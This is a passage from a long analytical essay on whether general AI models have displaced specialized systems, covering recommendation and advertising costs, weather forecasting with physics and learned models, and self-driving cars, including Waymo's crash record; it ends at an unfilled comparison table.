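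360Brew's lead was largest for members with few past actions, which again fits Ngo's expectation. It also lost less accuracy as time passed, because it could read a member's recent actions in the prompt. These results challenge the idea that changing data always protect specialized models. But 360Brew had learned from three to six months of activity by about 45 million LinkedIn members. It caught up with the production models only as the team added more of this data, so its performance doesn't show what an untuned Mixtral could do.

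LinkedIn called 360Brew "pre-production" in January 2025, and all the comparisons were offline. Offline tests can poorly predict what live users will do. In one of Kuaishou's experiments, a change to OneRec's training raised its predicted viewing rate by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%.

### The price of scoring every candidate

Kuaishou's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of having a general model score every candidate. The *OneRec Technical Report* says the recommendation system must handle more than 400,000 requests a second. At that rate all day, it would receive 34.6 billion requests, or 83 for each of the 416.2 million people who used the app on an average day in the third quarter of 2025.

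Kuaishou (2025) reported online marketing revenue of 20.1 billion yuan for that quarter, or about $31 million a day at 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Divided by 34.6 billion requests a day, that is 89 cents per thousand requests. The true figure is probably higher, because the request count assumes the system runs at full load all day.

OneRec generates 512 candidates per request. PLUM's prompt of 1,536 tokens covers about 100 watched videos, which gives a guide of roughly 15 tokens per video. OpenAI charged $0.05 per million input tokens for GPT-5 nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, at its August 2025 launch. The table uses that price because it matches the date of the revenue figures. It ignores the cost of the model's answers and assumes Kuaishou would spend at most 1% of its advertising revenue on scoring.

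| What the general model reads | Tokens per request | Cost per request | Cost compared with ad revenue | Price fall needed to reach 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history again for each of 512 candidates | 794,112 | $0.040 | 45 times | 4,460-fold |
| The history once, then 10,000 candidates | 151,536 | $0.0076 | 8.5 times | 850-fold |
| The history once, then 512 candidates | 9,216 | $0.00046 | 0.52 times | 52-fold |

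The middle row is based on Zhai and colleagues' statement that ranking can involve tens of thousands of candidates. Even in the cheapest case, scoring would cost about half of the advertising revenue. That case also favors the general model, because PLUM's 15 tokens per video rely on codes that a language model has to be trained to read, and titles and descriptions in ordinary text would take more tokens.

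If the average load were half the maximum, revenue per request would double and the required price falls would halve. Lower revenue would require larger price falls. Kuaishou (2026) reported online marketing revenue of 17.9 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. At that revenue and the same traffic, the required fall would be 58-fold instead of 52-fold.

OpenAI's cheapest input tokens cost $0.15 per million in July 2024, with GPT-4o mini, and a third of that 13 months later. If prices fell threefold every year from August 2025, the 52-fold fall would take about three and a half years and the 4,460-fold fall more than seven and a half. The cost of a given result can fall faster, as it did when GPT-6 Luna caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex at programming, but that doesn't lower the price of the cheapest tokens.

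Distillation would lower the cost much more quickly. Suppose the general model scores only one request in a thousand, and a small model learns from its answers and handles all the live traffic. If the general model reads the history once for all 512 candidates, its cost falls to about 0.05% of advertising revenue. It would still score nearly 18 billion candidates a day for the small model to learn from. Even if it reread the history for each candidate, it would cost about 4.5% of revenue, and scoring one request in ten thousand would bring that below 1%. The small model also costs money to run, but platforms already pay for models of this kind.

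Preparing user summaries in advance, as Meta does, also saves money. Reading 1,536 tokens of history once a day for each of Kuaishou's 416 million daily users would cost about $32,000, or 0.1% of the day's advertising revenue. A general model could therefore already process every user's history, but using it to consider every item for every user each time they scroll is still too expensive.

### The verdict for recommendation and advertising

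Separate specialists still do most of the recommendation and advertising work on the platforms that have published details. Meta's generative recommenders and Kuaishou's OneRec learned from their companies' own logs. Meta's smaller advertising models descend from GEM, but GEM covers only recommendation, so they count as separate specialists for the same reason that Stockfish does. At YouTube, the older retrieval model still contributed to most of the videos shown when He and colleagues wrote their paper. PLUM is the clearest example in this field of a descended specialist that came from a general language model and is in production.

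No major platform is known to run its feed on an untuned general model, so the strong form of the forecast fails about as clearly as it does for tables. People ask chatbots what to watch or buy, but this replaces a search or a friend's advice more than it replaces a feed. Many ranking models still use hand-made features, though models that read raw user histories are increasingly replacing them.

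The training premise holds better within a company than across the field. GEM benefits from combining data from several apps, and 360Brew matched dozens of dedicated models on past data. General language training, by contrast, gave PLUM only a small advantage once it had learned from enough YouTube data. The deployment premise fails for now because general models cost too much to run. Companies are moving toward fewer, larger models, and they use general models to describe new items, provide a starting point for training, or teach smaller models. Cheaper tokens would extend those roles, but a general model would still need access to the logs, which the platforms have little reason to share.

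## Weather forecasting

In 2019, the main weather centers forecast global weather by solving physics equations. By 2026, some of the largest also ran neural networks trained on decades of weather records. The networks are more accurate on most measures and need far less computation. But the physics models still run every day and produce most of the networks' training data.

### How a physics model makes a forecast

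The traditional method, numerical weather prediction, has two stages. In the first, called data assimilation, software combines new measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with the latest short-range forecast. The result, called the analysis, estimates the present state of the atmosphere at every point on a global grid.

Suppose the short-range forecast for one point is 20°C, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 18°C, with a typical error of 0.5 degrees. The software looks for the temperature *x* that minimizes

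*J*(*x*) = (*x* − 20)² / 1² + (*x* − 18)² / 0.5²

The answer is 18.4°C, which is closer to the thermometer's reading because the thermometer is more reliable. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) solves a much larger version of this problem, fitting measurements from many places and times at once.

In the second stage, the model moves the analysis forward a few minutes at a time, using equations for motion, heat and moisture. For example, if the wind blows from the west at 36 km an hour and the air 100 km to the west is 5 degrees colder, the temperature will fall by about 1.8 degrees in the next hour. Thunderstorms are too small for the grid, so scientists write approximate rules for their effects.

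People wrote the equations and rules in ECMWF's physics model, but this hand-built system makes better use of growing computation than the losing systems in Sutton's essay did. ECMWF narrowed its grid spacing from 40 km in 2000 to 9 km in 2016. Halving the spacing takes about eight times the computation, because the grid needs twice as many points in each horizontal direction and the time steps must be half as long. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that errors in ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts fell by 25% over 30 years. The physics model has improved slowly instead of levelling off.

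Small errors in the analysis grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 predict a storm in a city, the estimated chance of a storm there is 20%.

### How a learned model makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a neural network from Google DeepMind that contains no equations of motion. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. It then uses each prediction as the new current state, reaching ten days in 40 steps. It learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

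GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error. When a storm could take either of two paths, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a weak storm smeared across both, so its forecasts look blurred. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes how GenCast starts with random noise in place of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead and refines it in stages into a plausible successor to the two previous states. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast. As in the dedicated translation models of 2019, the probability of the whole result is the product of the probabilities of its steps, though each step here depends only on the two states before it. Different noise gives a different forecast, so GenCast can produce as many as needed. In tests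 on 2019 weather, it was more accurate than ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. Many of these combinations overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 1,320 separate tests.

### What each forecast costs

GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single specialized processor, while physics-based models need a supercomputer for every forecast. Training GenCast took five days on 32 of these processors, according to AIhub.

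Estimates of how much learned models save vary enormously. ECMWF (2025) said its learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as its physics model. Figures in slides from ECMWF (2026) imply a factor of 600,000. According to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, the US weather agency NOAA says its learned model uses 0.3% of the computing its physics model needs.

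AIFS needs less computation partly because its grid is coarser, with a spacing of about 30 km. A physics model that moved from 9 km to 30 km would also need roughly 37 times less computation. These figures also leave out the computation used to produce the training data. By the numbers in ECMWF's slides, producing ERA5 took as much computation as 83,000 high-resolution physics forecasts, though ECMWF only had to do it once and climate scientists use the data too.

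### AIFS in operation

ECMWF began running AIFS, its machine-learned weather model, four times a day as a test in October 2023 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). It put the single-forecast version into operation on 25 February 2025 and a 51-member ensemble on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF reported that both versions outperformed physics models by up to 20%. It runs both alongside its own physics model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS).

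Haiden's slides from June 2026 compare AIFS with the IFS in more detail. IFS forecasts of temperature near the ground have improved by about 1% a year, and AIFS adds another 10 to 15%, the equivalent of at least a decade of progress. In winter, the AIFS ensemble typically makes 10 to 20% fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics. But AIFS does worse than the IFS in mountainous areas, and its ensemble is not always better in Europe.

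ECMWF upgraded both the IFS and the AIFS on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves and snow cover. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that the AIFS's errors in wave height, measured against satellite observations, are about 10% smaller than those of the upgraded IFS. The upgrade also made the single AIFS forecast less smooth. This slightly reduced its average accuracy, but Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, consider the less blurred forecast more useful.

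ECMWF has not announced a date for retiring the IFS, and Haiden expects another major improvement in its temperature forecasts in 2027. NOAA told reporters that its learned models are not intended to replace its physics models, and one of its new systems combines forecasts from both.

### What the learned models take from physics

AIFS depends on ECMWF's physics model, the IFS, for training and for every forecast it makes. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running data assimilation over decades of old measurements, with a version of the IFS supplying the short-range forecasts. ECMWF trained AIFS on ERA5 and on more recent analyses, and AIFS starts each forecast from the current IFS analysis.

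A network can beat the physics model that produced its training data because observations correct that data. In the earlier example, the physics model forecast 20°C, but the thermometer reading lowered the analysis to 18.4°C. A network trained to predict the analysis learns from the corrected value, so if the physics model often runs too warm in similar weather, the network can avoid that error. Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA, told reporters that much of the learned models' gain in skill comes from training on analyses.

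The 2026 upgrade showed a drawback of this dependence. ECMWF improved how the IFS represents sea ice and the ocean, which changed the analysis. When the team started the old AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. They had only five months of trial data from the new IFS for retraining. Using these data alone in the final stage of training worked poorly, so they mixed them with older analyses. In parts of the Arctic, the retrained AIFS still had errors up to 30% larger than the old version had with the old analysis. When judged against measurements, however, its ensemble generally outperformed the IFS there.

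ECMWF is also trying to remove the dependence on physics-based analyses. *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, just after the scoring window closes, describes AI-DOP, a version of AIFS trained only on measurements. It takes in the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks, forms its own representation of the atmosphere and forecasts from that. Because it doesn't need an analysis first, it can produce a forecast within minutes of new data arriving. It runs daily in real time, but it is a prototype and uses only some of the available instruments. Meanwhile, ECMWF is producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the first data. Developers will therefore have new physics-based training data for years.

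### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A network trained on past weather might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported such failures in August 2025 in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

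The study took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 for each grid point and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, then looked for values that broke those records in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could set records at many neighboring points. The study compared HRES with GraphCast and two Chinese networks, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi.

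The networks mostly beat HRES when tested on all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every time range, with the widest gap in the first few days. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Testing only days when a record occurred can favor a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the cases in which a model forecast a record. HRES still did better.

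In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that the comparison was unfair. All the networks in the earlier study produce a single forecast that is meant to approximate the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

If tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching a record 40°C and a 90% chance of reaching 30°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 31°C. A network that perfectly minimized this error would therefore never predict the record. A physics model that simulated one future at random with the same odds would predict the record 10% of the time, which is the right frequency.

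Averaging can therefore explain why the networks predicted too few records, but not by itself why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. On a record day in this example, the network misses by 9 degrees. The random simulation misses by 10 degrees nine times out of ten and is exactly right the other time, for a root-mean-square error of about 9.5 degrees. To do better than the network, HRES must have used better information about those days or had a stronger tendency to predict extremes.

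Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They tested two learned systems from Google, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record occurred and 0 if not.

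| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics ensemble, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction, a simple formula fitted to past errors, removed most of the physics ensemble's complete misses. Many weather services apply a similar correction, so the corrected ensemble is the fairer comparison. The learned systems still had better Brier scores than the corrected ensemble.

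The result depends partly on which dataset is used as the true weather. ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking values for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but they agree on only 317,268. The learned systems lost much of their lead when scored against ERA5, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The learned systems did better again when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations. On that test, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days.

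The station results are good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as physics-based ensembles. However, they cover only one year and one kind of extreme, so they do not address the findings on cold and wind. ECMWF has also upgraded its physics-based ensemble since then. A weather service would still be unwise to base its warnings on a single forecast from a network like GraphCast.

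### Aurora and generality within the field

Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a test of whether one model of the atmosphere can serve many purposes. Its developers trained the model, which has about 1.3 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of weather reconstructions and climate simulations. They then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical storm tracks and detailed weather forecasts, and reported that it beat existing operational forecasts in all four.

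In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues list Aurora's paper among those in which learned models predicted storm tracks better than HRES, but they add that AI forecasts have larger errors in storm intensity than operational physics models do.

Aurora's wins over physics models support Sutton's lesson more directly than they support the training premise. One could isolate the benefit of broad training by comparing the version of Aurora tuned for pollution with an identical network trained only on pollution data. YouTube ran a similar comparison to test what Gemini contributed to its recommender. Ngo's version of the forecast suggests that the benefit should be largest for pollution, because pollution records are much shorter than temperature or wind records.

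ECMWF made its AIFS network more general by adding waves and snow to its forecasts of temperature and wind. A single model now produces all of these forecasts. But ECMWF still runs the European Union's global air-quality forecasts on the physics-based IFS, and the May upgrade improved them.

### What language models contribute

No major weather center is known to use a language model to calculate its forecasts. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review, treats language models and weather models as separate families, one trained mostly on text and the other on atmospheric data. The two families do share methods. AIFS is built around a Transformer, as *AIFS* (2024) explains, and GenCast works much like an image generator.

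The amount of data is one obstacle to forecasting weather with a language model. GenCast describes the atmosphere with 84 values at each of about 1.04 million grid points, or 87 million numbers. Written as text, a single state would take at least 87 million tokens, far more than a language model's prompt can hold, and a 15-day forecast would require the model to write 30 more states.

Language models deliver forecasts to users. Google announced WeatherNext 3 in September 2026 and plans to use it for weather information in Gemini, Search and Maps, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026). When someone asks Gemini about tomorrow's rain, WeatherNext 3 will have produced the forecast, so the task counts as the work of a specialized system.

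### The verdict for weather forecasting

ECMWF and NOAA still issue forecasts from hand-built physics models, alongside forecasts from AIFS and its American counterparts, which are separate specialized models trained only on weather data. Aurora's tuned versions come from a broader model, but that model covers only the atmosphere and oceans, so they count as separate specialized models too. There are no public figures on how often forecasters rely on each kind.

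General models have not taken over any weather forecasting, so the strong form of the prediction fails here. Within the field, Aurora and the wider range of tasks that AIFS now handles give some support to the premise that broader training helps, but training on text has made no known contribution to the weather forecasts themselves.

Weather forecasting supports Sutton's own lesson much better than it supports the claim that general models will displace specialized ones. In 2019, no major center used a learned model for its operational global forecasts. By 2026, learned models led on most measures of predicting next week's weather from today's. Physics-based models are still used to estimate today's weather from raw measurements. If AI-DOP or a similar system takes over that step too, physics-based models will lose their main remaining advantage, but the system that replaces them will also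 be specialized.

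## Self-driving cars

In 2020, Ngo wrote that he was confident that training on driving itself would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before generalization from other tasks did. By 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in several American cities, and they had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers there. Their software learned mostly from driving, but one part also draws on Google's general model Gemini, so Ngo's prediction is harder to judge.

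Ngo did not say how he would measure "superhuman". A workable test is whether a car has fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the same streets. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Ngo's prediction comes true if a car trained on driving passes well before any car whose skill comes mainly from training on other tasks. It fails if a general model with little driving data passes first or soon afterwards. If the first to pass is a general model fine-tuned on a lot of driving data, the result is in between and depends on how much the general training contributed.

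### From separate modules to one network

Older self-driving software divides the work into modules. Perception finds the cars, people and lanes around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where the cars and people will go, and planning chooses a path. Engineers decide what each module passes to the next.

A cyclist who is about to turn left may look over her shoulder. If the perception module passes on only her position, her speed and the label "cyclist", the planning module can't use the glance. Engineers could add a field for head direction, but they would have to think of every such clue in advance. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *EMMA*, a Waymo paper, that modules are easier to debug but that the fixed interfaces between them may adapt poorly to new surroundings.

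In an end-to-end design, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. During training, an error in the path can change any parameter in the network, including those that process the images. The network can therefore learn to use a cue such as a cyclist's glance without engineers specifying it. But when the car brakes for no obvious reason, engineers have no separate module to inspect.

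Developers can train all the parts of a self-driving system together, end to end, and still have the network output a list of objects that people and other programs can check, as Waymo does.

### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve run

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with three main parts. An encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path.

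The vision-language model is meant for situations that rarely appear in driving data. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo trained the model using Gemini and fine-tuned it on Waymo's own driving data. It is unclear from the company's wording whether Waymo started from Gemini's parameters or used Gemini as a teacher.

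Waymo's cars still use some rules. Before the car follows a path, a separate program checks it against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this program AI-based, so it is only partly hand-built. Waymo also gives the car detailed maps, which the driving model uses as another input.

Waymo's software once had separate models for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. The company has since moved to fewer, larger models, and says this lets "the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". This reasoning is close to Sutton's, though Waymo still calls the larger models "specialized".

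Tesla has removed more of the specialized structure from its driving system. Fortune (2025) reports that during 2024 the company replaced hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network, first in cities and then, at the end of September, on highways. According to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), the listing for a talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, the network uses cameras without lidar, radar or detailed maps. Tesla is adapting the same base model for its humanoid robot, Optimus.

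Elluswamy argues that a network can learn judgments that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive around a puddle. In a post quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he said training adjusts the whole system, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. It is unclear which hand-written checks Tesla has kept or whether its network started from a pretrained language model.

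Wayve, a London company, also trains one network to drive from sensor data. In 2024 it tested LINGO-2 on public roads. This model drives and describes its actions in words. It is unclear whether Wayve's current commercial software includes a language model.

Waymo, Tesla and Wayve disagree less than their public statements suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo now trains its driving model end to end, as Tesla and Wayve do. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar. He objects to letting an end-to-end network drive without an independent check. Waymo also has a commercial reason to object, because strict safety standards favor the company with the longest record.

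### How a large model teaches the one in the car

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car. The company trains them in data centers and then distills them into smaller models for the vehicle.

Suppose a recording shows a delivery van blocking the lane, and the driver behind it waits. A model trained only on the recording learns that waiting was the right answer. A large model might assign a 60% probability to waiting, 35% to passing on the left and 5% to everything else. A small model trained to reproduce these probabilities also learns that passing would have been reasonable.

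The large model can run slowly when it is used outside the car. If it needs two seconds per scene, a thousand copies can process a million scenes in about 33 minutes. But a car moving at 50 km an hour travels 28 meters in two seconds. Waymo wrote in August 2026 that vision-language models were still "too slow for real-time control" and poor at judging space. Its cars therefore rely on the encoder for quick reactions and use the vision-language model for slower hints.

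Waymo also distills the models it uses for simulation and for finding faults in the car's driving. In one simulation shown in Waymo (2026), a generative model produces camera and lidar images of a vehicle coming the wrong way. Waymo can train the driving model on many versions of such an event without endangering anyone.

Verification is another reason to keep some structure in the system. A car moving at 15 meters a second that brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 6), or about 19 meters, to stop. A simple program can therefore reject a path that heads at that speed toward a parked car 15 meters away. The program needs the parked car's position and the planned path as explicit numbers, which is why Waymo's model outputs them.

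Checking a path is easier than finding one, just as checking a proof in Lean is easier than finding one. But Lean is given the complete proof, while a program that checks a path relies on what the car's sensors and perception software detect. If they miss a pedestrian, a dangerous path can pass the check.

### What Gemini added to EMMA

Waymo's research model EMMA gives the best public measure of what a general model contributes to driving. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small version of Gemini, to handle driving tasks by answering questions. The prompt contains camera images, an instruction such as "go straight" and the car's recent positions. EMMA writes the car's future positions as text.

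The team tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes. The errors below are the average distance between the planned and actual positions over the next three seconds.

| Model | Average error (meters) |
|---|---|
| EMMA, starting from random parameters | 0.37 |
| A small network that receives the car's recent motion but no images | 0.35 |
| EMMA, starting from Gemini | 0.32 |
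| EMMA, starting from Gemini and trained further on Waymo's data | 0.29 |

Starting from Gemini reduced the error by 14%, and training on Waymo's data reduced it by another 9%. The table doesn't include a model trained on Waymo's data from random parameters. When YouTube ran the equivalent test for its recommender, most of Gemini's advantage disappeared, and the same could happen with driving.

The test is also too easy. A network with no view of the road did better than EMMA without Gemini, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can solve many scenes by extending the car's past path.

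On Waymo's own planning benchmark, EMMA had an error of 0.681 meters at five seconds ahead, compared with 0.628 for Wayformer, a specialized model. After further training on 24 million of Waymo's driving scenes, EMMA's error fell to 0.610, and to 0.543 when it also wrote out its reasoning first. EMMA therefore beat the specialist at five seconds only after this driving data was added to its general training. Each model had an advantage in the comparison, since Wayformer received inputs prepared with lidar and EMMA trained on far more driving.

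Training on several driving tasks at once also helped somewhat. A version that learned to plan, detect objects and map lanes was 5.5% better at detecting objects than a version trained only on that task. Planning improved by 1.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so this gain may be due to chance.

Several problems kept EMMA off the road. It couldn't use lidar or radar, and it considered at most four image frames, so it couldn't remember what had happened earlier in a drive. A version optimized for speed handled three frames a second, so a car traveling at 100 km an hour would cover more than 9 meters between plans. EMMA could list the objects it had detected and give reasons for its plan, but nothing guaranteed that either matched the path it chose. Testing it properly would have required expensive simulated camera images.

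Some of these problems have engineering solutions, and Waymo's current system uses several of them. It adds lidar and radar, distills large models and checks the path separately. It also gives the vision-language model a smaller role than EMMA did.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

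| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The top row represents about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because a self-driving car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

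Waymo's crash counts come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for all injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap.

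The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo's cars can also get help from a person at a remote center in confusing situations. The company says it has too few miles to compare deaths. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

The method behind the 271-million-mile results has been peer-reviewed, though the results have not. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* and covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer at intersections.

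Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reduction was 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in this study and in a smaller version covering 3.8 million miles. The smaller one has passed peer review, and Waymo lists the larger one as still under review.

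TechSpot reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found in August 2026 that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven few miles there during the study period. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outside researchers can calculate Waymo's rate only because the company publishes its mileage.

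### Why Tesla's crash reports can't settle the design dispute

Tesla has driven far fewer miles without a supervisor than Waymo. *Tesla AI VP Ashok Elluswamy*, a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, gives a total of about a million by September 2026. If this weak source is right, that is less than half a percent of Waymo's June total.

The earlier figures come from Tesla taxis in Austin that carried safety monitors. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* extends the count to 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. The comparisons with human drivers in both headlines are uneven because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact,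 which most human crash figures leave out.

Waymo, which reports under the same rules, had one crash every 98,000 miles by Dagens' count. However, Tesla's rate is uncertain because it is based on only 14 crashes. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for Tesla runs from about one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, which just includes Waymo's rate.

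Reports on Tesla's newer Cybercab are also hard to interpret. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab's driverless service, a period that extends past the scoring window. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, in tests with a driver on board.

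Tesla's driver-assistance software has covered far more miles, but a person supervises it and the roads vary. The share of miles off the highway in Tesla's reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter critical of Tesla. City driving is harder, so the crash rate could rise even if the software did not change.

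Even if Waymo's cars are safer than Tesla's, Waymo's software design may not be the reason. Its cars also use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company has many more years of driverless operation. The two companies also differ in where they drive and how people supervise the cars. To isolate the software's effect, a company would have to run both kinds of software on the same cars and the same streets. Thirumalai says Waymo has tried pure end-to-end systems and found them inadequate, but that is the company's own account.

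### Ngo's prediction

Ngo's prediction has come true on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars, which were trained on enormous amounts of driving data, have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver. No car that relies mainly on what a general model learned from other tasks has a comparable safety record.

Waymo's cars were already safer than human drivers before Gemini existed, so Gemini's role in Waymo's current system does not weaken this result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million driverless miles. Those miles ended in October 2023, and Google announced Gemini that December.

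Ngo's reasoning also holds up. He expected training on the task to work where data were plentiful, as they are for ordinary driving. Waymo uses a vision-language model for burning vehicles and other rare scenes, where driving data are scarce. A stricter version of the prediction remains open, because nobody has shown that a self-driving car can outperform human drivers everywhere they drive, including in snow, or outperform a sober and attentive driver.

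### The verdict for self-driving cars

Separate specialists do most of the driving in Waymo's cars, with help from a descended specialist, the vision-language model trained using Gemini. The checking program still uses hand-built physical limits and traffic rules. Tesla's network is probably also a separate specialist, unless it started from a general model. It is broader than a driving model because Tesla also uses it in a humanoid robot, but Tesla still has to adapt it for that job. Wayve's system is harder to classify because the role of language training in its commercial software is unclear.

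General models have taken over none of this work, so the strong form of the forecast fails. EMMA partly supports the training premise, since starting from Gemini reduced its errors, but the experiment can't show how much of that advantage would remain with enough driving data. The deployment premise fails more clearly, because a car needs an answer within a fraction of a second and its makers need a way to check that answer.

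Sutton's own lesson fits self-driving cars better than the forecast does. Tesla replaced hand-written rules with a learned network, and Waymo replaced many small models with a few large ones. In the slides for *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 talk about Waymo's research, Vanhoucke reports that driving models improve with size, data and the computation they use while running. Faster processors in cars would therefore allow larger models, and models derived from general ones could then do more of the driving.

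## What the seven cases share and where they differ

General models have not fully replaced specialized systems in any of the seven areas. They do much of the work in programming, some of it in translation, finance and medicine, and almost none in the rest.

| Area | Main systems in 2019 | Main systems in 2026 | Outcome | Strongest evidence against that verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
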